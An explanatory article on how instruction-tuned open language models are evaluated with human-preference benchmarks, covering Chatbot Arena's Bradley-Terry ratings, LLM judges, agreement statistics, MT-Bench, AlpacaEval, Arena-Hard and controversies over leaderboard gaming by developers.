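# Evaluating Instruction-Tuned Open Language Models on Human-Preference Benchmarks

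## What is being compared, and what does a preference benchmark measure?

Language models that answer questions and carry out requests are usually trained in two rounds. In the first, longer round, developers produce a *base model* by training a model on an enormous quantity of text to predict how the text continues. In the second, called *instruction tuning*, they train the base model on pairs of instructions and good responses. Since 2023, many developers of open models, which anyone can download and run, have taken those responses from another language model instead of from people.

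Researchers often evaluate the resulting models with a *preference benchmark*. Two models answer the same request, an evaluator picks the better answer, and many such picks produce a ranking. The evaluator may be a member of the public or a language model, sometimes the same model whose answers were used to train one of the two being compared. The ranking may therefore reflect the choice of evaluator as well as the quality of the models.

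### From base model to student

A base model can contain a lot of knowledge and still be a poor assistant. Given the text "What is the capital of Tanzania?", it may well continue with "What is the capital of Uganda?", because quiz questions often come in lists and nothing in its training identifies the text as a request.

Instruction tuning supplies what is missing. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*, give the standard form. A dataset contains $N$ pairs, each an instruction $x_i$ with its response $y_i$, and training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to make this loss as small as possible:

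$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln P_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Here $P_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability that the model produces exactly the response $y_i$ when given the instruction $x_i$, and the loss is the average of its negative logarithm. A response is a string of tokens (words or pieces of words), and its probability is the product of the token probabilities, each conditioned on the tokens before it. If a three-token response has token probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25, its probability is 0.1, and its term in the average is $-\ln 0.1$, about 2.3. If training raises all three token probabilities to 0.9, that term drops to about 0.32.

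When the responses come from another model, that model is the *teacher* and the model in training is the *student*. The formula stays the same. It does not measure whether a response is true or whether anyone would like it, so if the teacher got a fact wrong, the loss falls as the student learns to repeat the error. The student learns the teacher's tone and formatting along with its facts and mistakes. A comparison of two students with different teachers is therefore partly a comparison of the teachers' tone and formatting.

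Developers accept this mainly because the alternative takes so much human effort. *Self-Instruct* (2022), the paper behind much of the early synthetic data, notes that it is hard to have people write instruction data in bulk because inventing new tasks takes creativity and writing the solutions takes expertise. For *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues, 2023), more than 13,500 volunteers completed over 625,000 small jobs of writing, labelling and ranking. The resulting dataset has 161,443 messages, a few thousand of them synthetic, and just under 11,000 finished conversation trees, each consisting of an opening prompt and all its branching replies.

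Alpaca, the first well-known model trained on the output of a proprietary model, cost less than $600. In *Alpaca* (March 2023), Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues used 175 human-written instructions with answers as examples to prompt OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which generated 52,000 new instruction-response pairs for under $500. They then tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's base model LLaMA on these pairs, which took three hours on eight GPUs and cost less than $100. The procedure follows *Self-Instruct*, except that Alpaca's data came from a stronger model that already followed instructions, while in *Self-Instruct* a plain base model generates the data for its own tuning.

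Vicuna came out later the same month. The research group LMSYS, in *Vicuna* (2023), tuned LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had posted on ShareGPT.com. People had written the questions in this data, and the teacher model, ChatGPT, had written only the answers. LMSYS computed the loss only on the chatbot's replies, so Vicuna learned to write those and not the users' messages. Training the 13-billion-parameter version cost about $300.

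The practice spread beyond academic groups with small budgets. Xu and colleagues cite Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a 2024 model whose tuning data included responses from Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, which is more than a hundred times its size.

### What "open" covers

An open model has at least open weights, meaning that the developer publishes the numbers that training produced, so anyone with the hardware can run the model or tune it further. Developers decide separately whether to release the training data. Taori and colleagues released Alpaca's data and training recipe immediately but held back the weights while they asked Meta for guidance. LMSYS initially released Vicuna's weights and code but had no plan to release the conversations used to train it. OpenAssistant published its code and data under a fully permissive licence.

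A student model can be free to download while the terms of its base model and its teacher still restrict its use. Taori and colleagues barred commercial use of Alpaca, partly because LLaMA's licence did and partly because OpenAI's terms forbade using its models' output to develop competitors.

Access to the training data matters for evaluation. With the weights alone, an outsider can test how a student model answers but must rely on the developer to say whose answers it learned from. This becomes a practical problem when the evaluator is also a language model, because it may be the teacher or a model related to the teacher.

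### Why open-ended answers have no key

Most benchmarks for language models have fixed questions, often multiple choice, and a program marks the responses against an answer key. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, grant that such tests are cheap and reproducible, but object that the questions are not open-ended, while people's actual requests very often are. Someone might, for example, ask a model to write to their landlord about the damp, politely, but making it clear that they are running out of patience. Many different letters would do, and no list of correct answers could distinguish the better ones from the worse. For many complex tasks, they argue, a definitive correct answer is hard to establish and sometimes unattainable.

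If people graded each letter out of ten, one person might give a seven to a letter that another would give a nine. Chiang and colleagues rejected absolute scores because it is difficult to hold a large crowd of users to the same grading standard. Two people who grade differently can still agree that the first letter is better than the second. On Chatbot Arena, the public website that the paper introduces, a visitor types any request and sees answers from two anonymous models side by side. The visitor then votes for one of them, or presses "tie" or "both are bad", and learns the models' names only after voting.

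Each such decision is a *verdict*. The simplest summary of many verdicts is the *win rate*, the share of comparisons that a model wins, with ties usually counting as half. Arena-style leaderboards fit a Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns results between many different pairs into one strength score per model. A win rate was enough for Alpaca's first evaluation, which compared only two models. Five of its student authors compared its answers blind with those of its teacher model, text-davinci-003. Alpaca won 90 comparisons to 89, a win rate of 50.3%, though this result alone does not establish that the two models were equal in ability.

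### What a vote leaves out

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, offer a simple model of how a person votes. The voter perceives the two answers as having quality $q_a$ and $q_b$, and has a threshold $r$ below which no answer is acceptable. If both are below $r$, the vote is "both are bad". Otherwise it goes to the answer with the higher perceived quality.

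A vote leaves out several things about the answers' quality. It doesn't show how much better the preferred answer is, so a vote for a slightly better answer counts as much as a vote for a vastly better one. If the benchmark offers only "A" or "B", it also doesn't show how good the answers are, so a choice between two excellent answers is recorded the same way as a choice between two useless ones.

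Chen and colleagues found that Arena users became harder to satisfy without changing their minds about which model was better. They analyzed 1,260,967 votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models whose versions never changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month; the average share over the whole sample was 17.1%. In 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend. This supports using pairwise comparison to rank models, but a stable rank does not show whether users find a model's answers acceptable.

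Most importantly, a preference benchmark measures perceived quality, which can differ from correctness. Taori and colleagues report that Alpaca, when asked for the capital of Tanzania, named Dar es Salaam, the largest city and the capital until 1974, instead of Dodoma. If that answer appeared in a fluent, informative paragraph beside the single word "Dodoma", a voter who didn't know the capital might well choose the paragraph, and people tend to ask questions they can't answer themselves. The vote would accurately record the voter's preference but be misleading about which answer was right. Using a model as the judge does not necessarily solve this problem. LMSYS, which used OpenAI's GPT-4 as an early judge of Vicuna, noticed that GPT-4 was not very good at judging coding and mathematics.

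How well a preference reflects quality depends on the request. The quality of the letter to the landlord is mostly a matter of what the sender would want to send, so a preference is close to a direct measure of it. For a question about drug doses, a preference is a proxy for quality, and it gets worse the less the voter knows.

### Agreement on verdicts and agreement on rankings

Evaluators come in three kinds. Human voters read both answers and choose between them. A *judge* is a language model that receives the request with one or both answers and writes a verdict or a grade. A *reward model* is trained on preference data, such as the rankings by OpenAssistant's volunteers, to give a single answer a numerical score for quality.

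The usual argument for replacing voters with either sort of model is that the model agrees with them. This can mean that the evaluator agrees with voters about individual pairs of answers or that its combined verdicts rank models in the same order as the voters' do, and one can be true without the other. Research on search engines makes the same distinction. *Does UMBRELA Work on Other LLMs?* (2025), which tests language models as graders of search results, reports agreement on labels separately from agreement on leaderboards.

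For single verdicts the common measure is *Cohen's kappa*. Raw agreement flatters an evaluator, because two evaluators who both tossed coins would agree half the time. Kappa subtracts the agreement that chance would give, $p_e$, from the observed agreement, $p_o$, and divides by the most that anyone could have gained over chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

If a judge and the voters agree on 60% of pairs and chance would give 50%, kappa is 0.10/0.50, or 0.2. The agreement expected by chance depends on how often the judge and the voters choose each side. If both chose the left-hand answer 80% of the time, they would agree on 68% of pairs by chance ($0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2$), and the same 60% agreement would give a kappa of −0.25, which is worse than chance.

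For rankings there are two common measures. Take four models that voters and a judge rank as follows, with the middle two changing places:

| Model | Rank by voters | Rank by judge | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 0 |

*Kendall's tau* looks at every pair of models and asks whether the two rankings put them in the same order. It is the number of pairs in the same order, minus the number in opposite order, divided by the number of pairs. Four models make six pairs, of which only B and C are reversed, so tau is $(5-1)/6$, or 0.67. *Spearman's rho* uses the distances between ranks. With $n$ models and no ties,

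$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between a model's two ranks. Here that is $1 - 12/60$, or 0.8. Both measures run from −1 for a reversed ranking to 1 for an identical one, but 0.67 and 0.8 describe the same single swap, and a reader who compares one study's tau with another's rho will go wrong. Some papers add a plainer figure. *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of open-ended legal tasks, also reports the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order, which in this example is five in six.

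Neither tau nor rho depends on where in the table the swap happens. If A and B had changed places instead, neither number would change, even though the leaderboard would have a new winner.

A judge's agreement with voters on individual verdicts does not determine whether it ranks models as they do, because scattered errors largely cancel in a ranking, while even a few errors can change it if they all favor the same model. Suppose voters and a judge each prefer model A to model B on 60% of requests, but the judge's choice on each request is independent of the voters'. They will agree 52% of the time, as expected by chance, so kappa is zero. Over a thousand requests, both will still rank A first. Now suppose voters prefer A on 52 of 100 requests and a judge agrees with them on 95, but chooses B in all five disagreements. Kappa is high, at 0.90, but the judge ranks B first.

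Researchers have often reported that judges differ from people on many items but still rank models much as people do. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested this as a preregistered hypothesis. Five judges re-decided 4,000 Arena comparisons among nine models that already had human votes. Agreement on verdicts was low, with a median kappa of 0.22. Han and Kim predicted a median tau above 0.8 for agreement on rankings, but it was 0.67, and individual judges ranged from 0.17 to 0.89. Nine models make 36 pairs, so the best judges reversed two pairs relative to the voters and the worst reversed fifteen.

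Each comparison had one vote from one user, so a low kappa reflects both the judge's errors and the whims of individual voters. The judges are also measured against the voters' taste. Two cheap judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, agreed more closely with the votes than the larger Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did. Han and Kim conclude that the cheap judges' preferences are closer to those of Arena voters, but not that their verdicts are more often correct.

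## How do people's votes become a ranking, and how far can it be trusted?

Han and Kim used human votes from Chatbot Arena as the standard for their judges. The value of that standard depends on who votes, what they ask about, and how the site turns votes into scores. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched Chatbot Arena in spring 2023. They renamed it LMArena in 2024, turned it into a company in April 2025, and shortened the name to Arena in January 2026.

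### From a vote to a score

Arena ranks models only on blind votes. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after the models' names appear don't count, and neither do votes in "side by side" mode, where visitors choose the models. After each vote, the site draws a new pair of models, even if the visitor continues the same chat.

Each blind vote joins all the earlier ones in a Bradley–Terry model. Every model has a score $r$, and on the usual 400-point scale the chance that model $a$ beats model $b$ is

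$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(r_b - r_a)/400}}$$

Two models with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. If $a$ leads by 100 points, the exponent is −0.25, $10^{-0.25}$ is about 0.56, and $a$'s chance is 1/1.56, or 64%. A 200-point lead gives 76%. The predictions depend only on score differences, so adding 50 points to every model's score would not change them.

Arena chooses the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. Suppose model A has won 64 of 100 votes against B, B has won 64 of 100 against C, and A has never been compared with C. The best fit puts A 100 points above B and B 100 points above C, which predicts that A would beat C 76% of the time. The text leaderboard needs this kind of inference because many pairs of models have never been compared. On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) listed 427 models and 9,241,799 votes, an average of only about 100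 votes per possible pair. Raw win rates would also overrate any model that happened to face weak opponents.

The method assumes one number per model is enough. If C were unusually good at the sort of request A handles badly, it might beat A more often than the scores predict, and the formula cannot account for that.

### How precise the scores are

Arena publishes each score with a confidence interval, a range that allows for chance in which votes came in. It also gives a rank spread, the best and worst ranks consistent with the intervals. In mid-November 2026, Arena scored the top text model at 1526 ± 10 on 4,273 votes and the second at 1522 ± 5 on 20,779. The second model had nearly five times as many votes and an interval half as wide, about as expected, because the width shrinks with the square root of the number of votes. Both models had a rank spread of 1 to 3, so it was unclear from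 the votes which was better.

Small leads take many votes to establish. A model with a 100-point lead wins 64% of the time, and about 45 direct comparisons would usually be enough to distinguish that from an even match. With a 10-point lead, it wins 51.4% of the time, and about 4,600 comparisons would be needed. The problem is worse when Arena divides its votes into narrower categories. In one category of LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025), the model in sixth place had 204 votes, an interval of ±44 points and a rank spread of 1 to 55.

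These intervals account only for random variation in which votes were collected. If the voters share a taste that other people don't, collecting more votes will measure that taste more precisely.

### What a draw means

*Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that 30 to 40% of the votes in three Arena datasets were draws. Arena's method counts a draw as half a win for each model, which pulls the two models' scores together. If one model leads by 100 points, it is expected to average 0.64 wins per vote. A draw gives it only 0.5, so its score falls and its opponent's rises.

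In chess this makes sense, because holding a much stronger player to a draw is an achievement. But if someone asks two chatbots for the capital of France, both will say Paris, and we learn very little from that draw about which is better at anything else. Tang and colleagues suspected that most draws in Arena were of this kind.

They tested the idea by going through the votes in order, predicting each battle's outcome from the current scores and then updating the scores. The largest set had 106,000 text battles among 55 models. Skipping the updates for draws improved their predictions by 1.1% in relative terms for the Bradley–Terry model and by 0.5 to 3% for the three other rating systems they tried, even though the predictions still covered draws. Skipping the same number of battles at random made no difference, so the gain did not come from using less data.

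Tang and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 grade 3,000 of the requests for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest requests and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. The gap between the two models' scores hardly affected the chance of a draw, which is evidence against the idea that a draw indicates equal ability.

How ties are counted has little effect on the order of the leaderboard. Arena also publishes a version without ties, which, going by the vote counts, make up roughly a quarter of the leading models' votes. Removing them moves Kimi K3, the highest-ranked open model, from 20th to 22nd. The gaps between scores widen, because counting a tie as half a win pulls every win rate towards 50%. Without ties, the top model's lead over Kimi K3 grows from 39 points to 49. A reader comparing point gaps from two leaderboards therefore needs to know how each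 one treats ties.

### Where open models stand

In mid-November 2026 the top 19 places on the text leaderboard all belonged to proprietary models. The four highest-ranked open-weight models came from three Chinese developers, Moonshot, Z.ai and Xiaomi:

| Model | Developer | Rank | Rank spread | Score | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 20 | 11–32 | 1487 ± 4 | 41,402 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 24 | 9–50 | 1485 ± 10 | 3,995 |
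| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | 28 | 15–47 | 1482 ± 5 | 31,604 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Xiaomi | 31 | 13–54 | 1480 ± 9 | 4,064 |

A large gap in rank can reflect a small difference in win rate. By the formula, Kimi K3, in 20th place, would win about 44% of its comparisons with the top model, counting ties as half. The models in 20th and 50th place are only 16 points apart, so the higher one would win about 52% of the time.

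The early student models rank near the bottom of the list. The 13-billion-parameter Vicuna is 393rd out of 427, and an Alpaca of the same size is 416th. The LLaMA base model of that size is 426th, so voters did favor the instruction-tuned models over it.

An open model's standing also depends on what people ask it to do. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that in July 2026 Kimi K3 passed Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on Arena's test of front-end coding (building the visible part of a website). But on the mid-November text leaderboard, Fable 5 was fifth, 15 places above Kimi K3.

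### Who votes, and on what

Arena's voters choose to take part, so they are not a random sample of chatbot users or of the public. The company describes them as a mix of AI enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users. Anyone can vote, and can do so repeatedly. People with an interest in the result may therefore try to manipulate it, and Arena maintains safeguards against that.

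Voters' requests lean towards computing. By Arena's count, 3,086,586 of the text votes, almost exactly a third, concern software and IT services. The ranking might therefore be more helpful to a programmer than to someone who wants help with letters to their landlord.

The mixture also changes over time. In March 2026 Arena began converting a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into battles partway through, and in May it started counting the resulting votes. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that these requests tend to be longer and harder, with more coding. It also reports that people voting in these battles favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had been talking to. Arena now corrects for both biases by adding terms to the Bradley–Terry formula that estimate how much each one helps a model, which keeps that advantage out of the model's score.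 Style control, its adjustment for length and formatting, works the same way, and such corrections can remove only biases that someone has thought to look for.

Voters may also choose badly. Surge AI, a company that sells data labelling, reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one example, the winning answer made up something Dorothy says in *The Wizard of Oz*. Surge AI has a commercial reason to find fault with free, untrained voters, and its figure measures disagreement with its own staff. Still, the example shows the same failure as the confident paragraph about Dar es Salaam.

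Even a careful voter's single choice is weak evidence about which model is better overall. In the text battles that Tang and colleagues studied, Bradley–Terry scores predicted the winner of only 61% of the decisive votes, compared with 50% by chance. Some predictions failed because voters can be arbitrary, and others because the models were closely matched. Even perfect scores could not predict much better than chance when two models are 10 points apart. The same noise partly explains the low kappa that Han and Kim found.

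### The Llama 4 Maverick case

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model, and a different version of it went straight to second place on the leaderboard. Meta had submitted "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", which was customized to appeal to human voters. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, a press report from that spring, users were confused because the model they had downloaded did not seem that good.

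Arena said in a statement, reproduced in Willison (2025), that Meta should have made this clearer and that Meta's reading of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers". Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles and added the public version to its site.

The difference between the two versions was large. The sample ratings in *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's release of its ranking code, put the experimental version six points above Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The public version is 260th on the November 2026 leaderboard, 99 places below Gemini 2.5 Flash. The comparison is rough, because the two lists use different votes and Arena's style adjustment would count against a chatty model, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

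Voters honestly preferred the experimental model's answers, and the score recorded their preference accurately. The score was misleading because readers took it for the score of the model they could download, and because Meta had tuned the experimental version for exactly what Arena measures.

### Private tests and unequal data

Three weeks later, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Maverick was part of a pattern. They examined about 2 million battles from January 2024 to April 2025, involving 243 models from 42 developers. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had models on the leaderboard, and they say they began the study after one of those models seemed to appear in too few battles.

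"The Leaderboard Illusion" first objects to private testing. A developer could submit many unreleased variants of a model under code names, see how each one scored, and publish only the best. Meta was testing 27 variants in the month before Llama 4 came out.

Publishing only the best score from several variants raises the published score even when the variants are equally good. Suppose a developer submits 27 equal variants and Arena measures each to within ±10 points, a standard error of about 5. On average, the highest of the 27 measurements will be about two standard errors too high, so the developer can announce a score about 10 points above the true one. In the November 2026 table, 10 points would have lifted Kimi K3 from 20th to about 10th.

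Arena replied with a similar figure, a boost of around 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and added that the boost disappears as new votes come in. It objected to a larger estimate of more than 100 points, which came from a simulation in which Singh and colleagues had chosen the spread of the scores. It also disputed their experiment in which two copies of the same model scored 1069 and 1054. Arena correctly pointed out that these scores were consistent with each other, since the intervals were around 20 points either way. But a developer who can withdraw the lower score still gains from the noise until new votes correct it.

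The more serious disagreement is about variants that really differ. If voters prefer the style of one of the 27, new votes will confirm its lead. Arena considers this a benefit, since a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. Singh and colleagues call it overfitting, meaning the model gets better at Arena without getting better in general. The Maverick case favours their view, at least when the developer releases a different variant from the one that wins the votes.

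The second charge was that some developers got far more data than others. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7% and 41 fully open-source models 8.9%. Arena countered that open models' share was 40.9% and that the paper had left out open-weight models such as Llama. The paper's two categories of open model add up to 38.6%, which is close to Arena's figure. Google and OpenAI together had still received about as much data as those 124 models. Arena said it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience.

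This matters because developers can train on the data they receive. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on Arena-Hard, an automatic benchmark built from Arena requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena pointed out that Arena-Hard has only 500 requests and uses a language model as its judge. The experiment therefore shows that Arena data helps with Arena-like requests, but not how much it would raise a score from human voters.

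The third charge was that Arena had quietly stopped showing 205 of the 243 models but officially listed 47 as retired. Of the 205, 64% were open. A retired model keeps its score, but all its votes come from the requests and opponents it met while it was being shown, and the Bradley–Terry model compares it with newer models as if nothing had changed.

Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every score, including those from private tests, and to cap private variants, suggesting at most three at a time. Arena did neither. In May 2025, it said it would list retired models publicly and, if a developer had tested more than 10 variants, mark the score as "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in (LMArena, 2025). The current rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), still let developers test several variants privately and withdraw them. A developer that wants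 a score before general release must now confirm in writing that the model on the site is identical to the one it will release. Arena also reweights votes so that showing some models more often does not bias the scores, but this does not change who receives the data.

### Who pays for the ranking

Arena has had industry money from the beginning. Chiang and colleagues thanked Google, the venture capital firm a16z and others for their support when it was still an academic project. In September 2025 LMArena announced a commercial product, AI Evaluations, which sells companies detailed reports on how their models perform with Arena's users. By June 2026 it was bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year, more than three times the rate in December, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026). Customers pay based on how much they use the service, not through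 fixed subscriptions.

Arena's customers include the laboratories whose models it ranks, which is a conflict of interest, though Singh and colleagues did not accuse Arena of changing scores for money. The best protection would be for outsiders to recompute the leaderboard. In May 2025 Arena promised to release all the votes behind the leaderboard from that July. In its April 2026 policy, Arena says only that it releases "a fraction of the data", which is enough to check the method but not to reproduce the current scores.

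## How do MT-Bench, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard replace the voter with a model?

A developer comparing several versions of a model during training cannot wait for Arena's visitors to cast thousands of votes on each one. MT-Bench, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard avoid the wait by using a fixed set of requests, or *prompts*, and a language model as the judge. In 2024, testing one model cost $10 to $20.

| Benchmark | Prompts | Baseline model | Usual judge | Score |
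|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 80, each with a follow-up | None | GPT-4 | Mean grade from 1 to 10 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Win rate |
| Arena-Hard v0.1 | 500 | GPT-4-0314 | GPT-4 Turbo | Weighted win rate |
| Arena-Hard v2.0 | 500, plus 250 for creative writing | o3-mini for the 500 | Gemini 2.5 | Weighted win rate with style control |

### MT-Bench: grading each answer alone

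*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang et al., 2023) introduces MT-Bench, a set of two-turn questions with ten in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, mathematics, coding, science and the humanities. In one question, the model writes a blog post about a trip to Hawaii and must then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. GPT-4 grades each reply from 1 to 10, and the model's score is the mean of the 160 grades.

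This takes little computation, because a new model needs only its own 160 grades, however many models are already on the list. Zheng and colleagues point out that grades may miss small differences that a side-by-side comparison would reveal, and that they are likely to shift more than pairwise verdicts when the judge changes.

In 2023 the scores were well spread out. The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA base model scored 2.61, Alpaca 4.53 and Vicuna 6.39, the same order as on Arena. GPT-3.5 scored 7.94 and GPT-4 8.99.

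To check the judge, Zheng and colleagues collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, and converted GPT-4's grades into pairwise verdicts. Excluding ties, which removes a large part of the data, GPT-4 agreed with the human experts 85% of the time on first-turn answers, compared with 81% between experts. With ties included, the figures were 60% and 63%. When GPT-4 compared answers directly, its agreement with people rose from about 70% for closely matched models, where developers most need help, to nearly 100% for very unequal ones.

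### AlpacaEval 2: one opponent for everyone

Comparing every model's answers side by side with every other model's takes 45 pairings for ten models and 4,950 for a hundred. AlpacaEval instead compares each candidate with a single baseline model, so a new candidate needs only one set of comparisons.

Its 805 prompts come from five earlier test sets and resemble what people typed into Alpaca's public demo. As Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, describe the procedure, GPT-4 Turbo supplies the baseline answers and also acts as the judge. For each prompt $i$ the judge sees the two answers in random order and returns a probability $p_i$ that the candidate's is better. The win rate is the average:

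$$\text{win rate} = \frac{100}{805} \sum_{i=1}^{805} p_i$$

If there were only three prompts, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2, the win rate would be 50%. Because the score uses probabilities, an uncertain verdict moves it less than a confident one.

The baseline scores 50% by definition. In early 2024, Claude 3 Opus scored 29.0% and the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca 2.6%. AlpacaEval also publishes a length-controlled win rate, which estimates what the result would be if both answers were equally long.

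### Arena-Hard: difficult prompts and weighted verdicts

Many of the prompts people type into Arena are too easy to distinguish good models from one another. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, built Arena-Hard by filtering them:

1. They started with 200,000 Arena prompts and removed duplicates, multi-turn conversations and anything not in English.
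2. Software grouped the rest into about 4,000 topics.
3. GPT-4 Turbo gave each prompt a point for each of seven qualities: specificity, domain knowledge, complexity, problem-solving, creativity, technical accuracy and real-world application.
4. They discarded prompts with fewer than six points and topics that averaged fewer than five.
5. They picked 250 of the remaining topics at random and took two prompts from each.

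"Yo, what up my brother" earned no points, while a request for a program that counts the faces in each frame of a video earned all seven. The filter brought the ranking much closer to Arena's. In a test with one verdict per prompt, Arena-Hard's ranking of 20 models had a Spearman's rho of 0.95 with Arena's, compared with 0.65 and 0.73 for two random sets of 500 Arena prompts. The filter also made the test narrower. Most of the prompts that passed are technical problems, and a request for a letter to a landlord would probably not get six points.

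The judge writes its own answer to the prompt before comparing the candidate's answer with the baseline's. It then chooses one of five labels: the first answer is much better, slightly better, about equal, slightly worse or much worse. It judges every pair twice, once in each order, which makes 1,000 verdicts per model.

*Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) gives the rule for converting the judge's verdicts into wins. An answer rated much better earns three wins, an answer rated slightly better earns one, and a tie gives each side half a win. Suppose a candidate's ten verdicts are two strong wins, three slight wins, one tie, three slight losses and one strong loss. The candidate gets $6 + 3 + 0.5 = 9.5$ wins and the baseline gets $3 + 3 + 0.5 = 6.5$, so the candidate's score is 9.5/16, or 59%. If strong and slight wins counted the same, it would be 55%. Serious mistakes lower the score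 more under this weighting, since one strong loss cancels three slight wins.

Arena-Hard fits a Bradley–Terry model to the weighted wins and converts the resulting scores into win rates against the baseline. Every comparison includes the baseline, so the fit has no indirect results to combine. Without style control, each win rate is just the weighted share of wins.

Version 2.0, which appeared in spring 2025 in LMArena's *Arena-Hard-Auto* collection, has 500 new prompts about coding and mathematics. It also adds 250 creative-writing prompts, which partly offset the first version's bias toward technical prompts.

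### How closely the rankings match Arena's

Li and colleagues compared the three benchmarks on the same 20 models, using Arena's English-language ranking of 13 April 2024 as the standard. They also counted how many pairs of models each benchmark could separate, meaning the two scores' confidence intervals did not overlap.

| Benchmark | Spearman's rho | Kendall's tau | Pairs separated |
|---|---|---|---|
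| MT-Bench | 0.90 | 0.64 | 22.6% |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 0.92 | 0.78 | 83.2% |
| Arena-Hard v0.1 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 87.4% |

The benchmarks have almost equal rho values, but MT-Bench left more than three-quarters of the pairs unresolved, so much of its ranking could have changed with a different set of questions.

The figures in the papers' abstracts are higher. Li and colleagues report a 98.6% correlation for Arena-Hard after applying style control to both rankings and using only Arena's votes on hard English prompts. Dubois and colleagues report a rho of 0.94 for AlpacaEval across 38 models, or 0.98 with length control. The length-controlled version reached only 0.92 on Li's 20 models, so the correlation depends partly on which models are compared.

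*On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, November 2025) compared the benchmarks with Arena's style-controlled ranking from April 2025, using 23 models that ranged from Gemini 2.0 Flash down to a 2-billion-parameter Gemma. It reported each benchmark's rho alone and after averaging the benchmark's ranking with that of IFEval, which uses a program to check whether answers obey precise instructions, such as ones about formatting.

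| Benchmark | Rho alone | Rho averaged with IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 0.905 | 0.946 |
| Arena-Hard, style-controlled | 0.882 | 0.936 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.761 | 0.891 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 0.746 | 0.925 |
| IFEval | 0.919 | |

The middle column is the one to compare with the claims at release. AlpacaEval's agreement with Arena had fallen a long way, and Liu and colleagues suggest that one reason is that stronger models are harder to rank. The change of standard also explains some of the fall. Against Arena's ranking without style control, length-controlled AlpacaEval reached 0.815 and Arena-Hard 0.936, so Arena-Hard had barely declined since its release.

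IFEval uses no judge and doesn't try to measure what people like, yet on its own it matched the style-controlled Arena ranking better than either judge-based benchmark in the comparison. When models range from very weak to very strong, almost any test that stronger models do better on will produce a high correlation, so a rho of 0.9 is weak evidence that a judge's rankings reflect voters' preferences.

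### Why the choice of baseline matters

Using a baseline saves money by replacing a direct comparison of two candidates with a comparison of each to the baseline. This works poorly if the baseline is much stronger than the candidates. Suppose three candidates, A, B and C, have true Bradley–Terry scores 50 points apart, and each answers 500 prompts. The table shows each candidate's expected wins against a baseline with the same score as B and against one 600 points stronger.

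| Candidate | Score | Wins against a baseline at 1000 | Wins against a baseline at 1600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1050 | 286 (57%) | 20 (4.0%) |
| B | 1000 | 250 (50%) | 15 (3.1%) |
| C | 950 | 214 (43%) | 12 (2.3%) |

The candidates are equally far apart in both cases, but their results against the strong baseline span less than two percentage points. Random variation also shrinks, but by less. If the candidates' results are independent, B would tie with or beat A in about one run in 80 against the evenly matched baseline and in more than one in five against the strong one. A baseline that is far too weak causes the same problem by putting every candidate near 100%.

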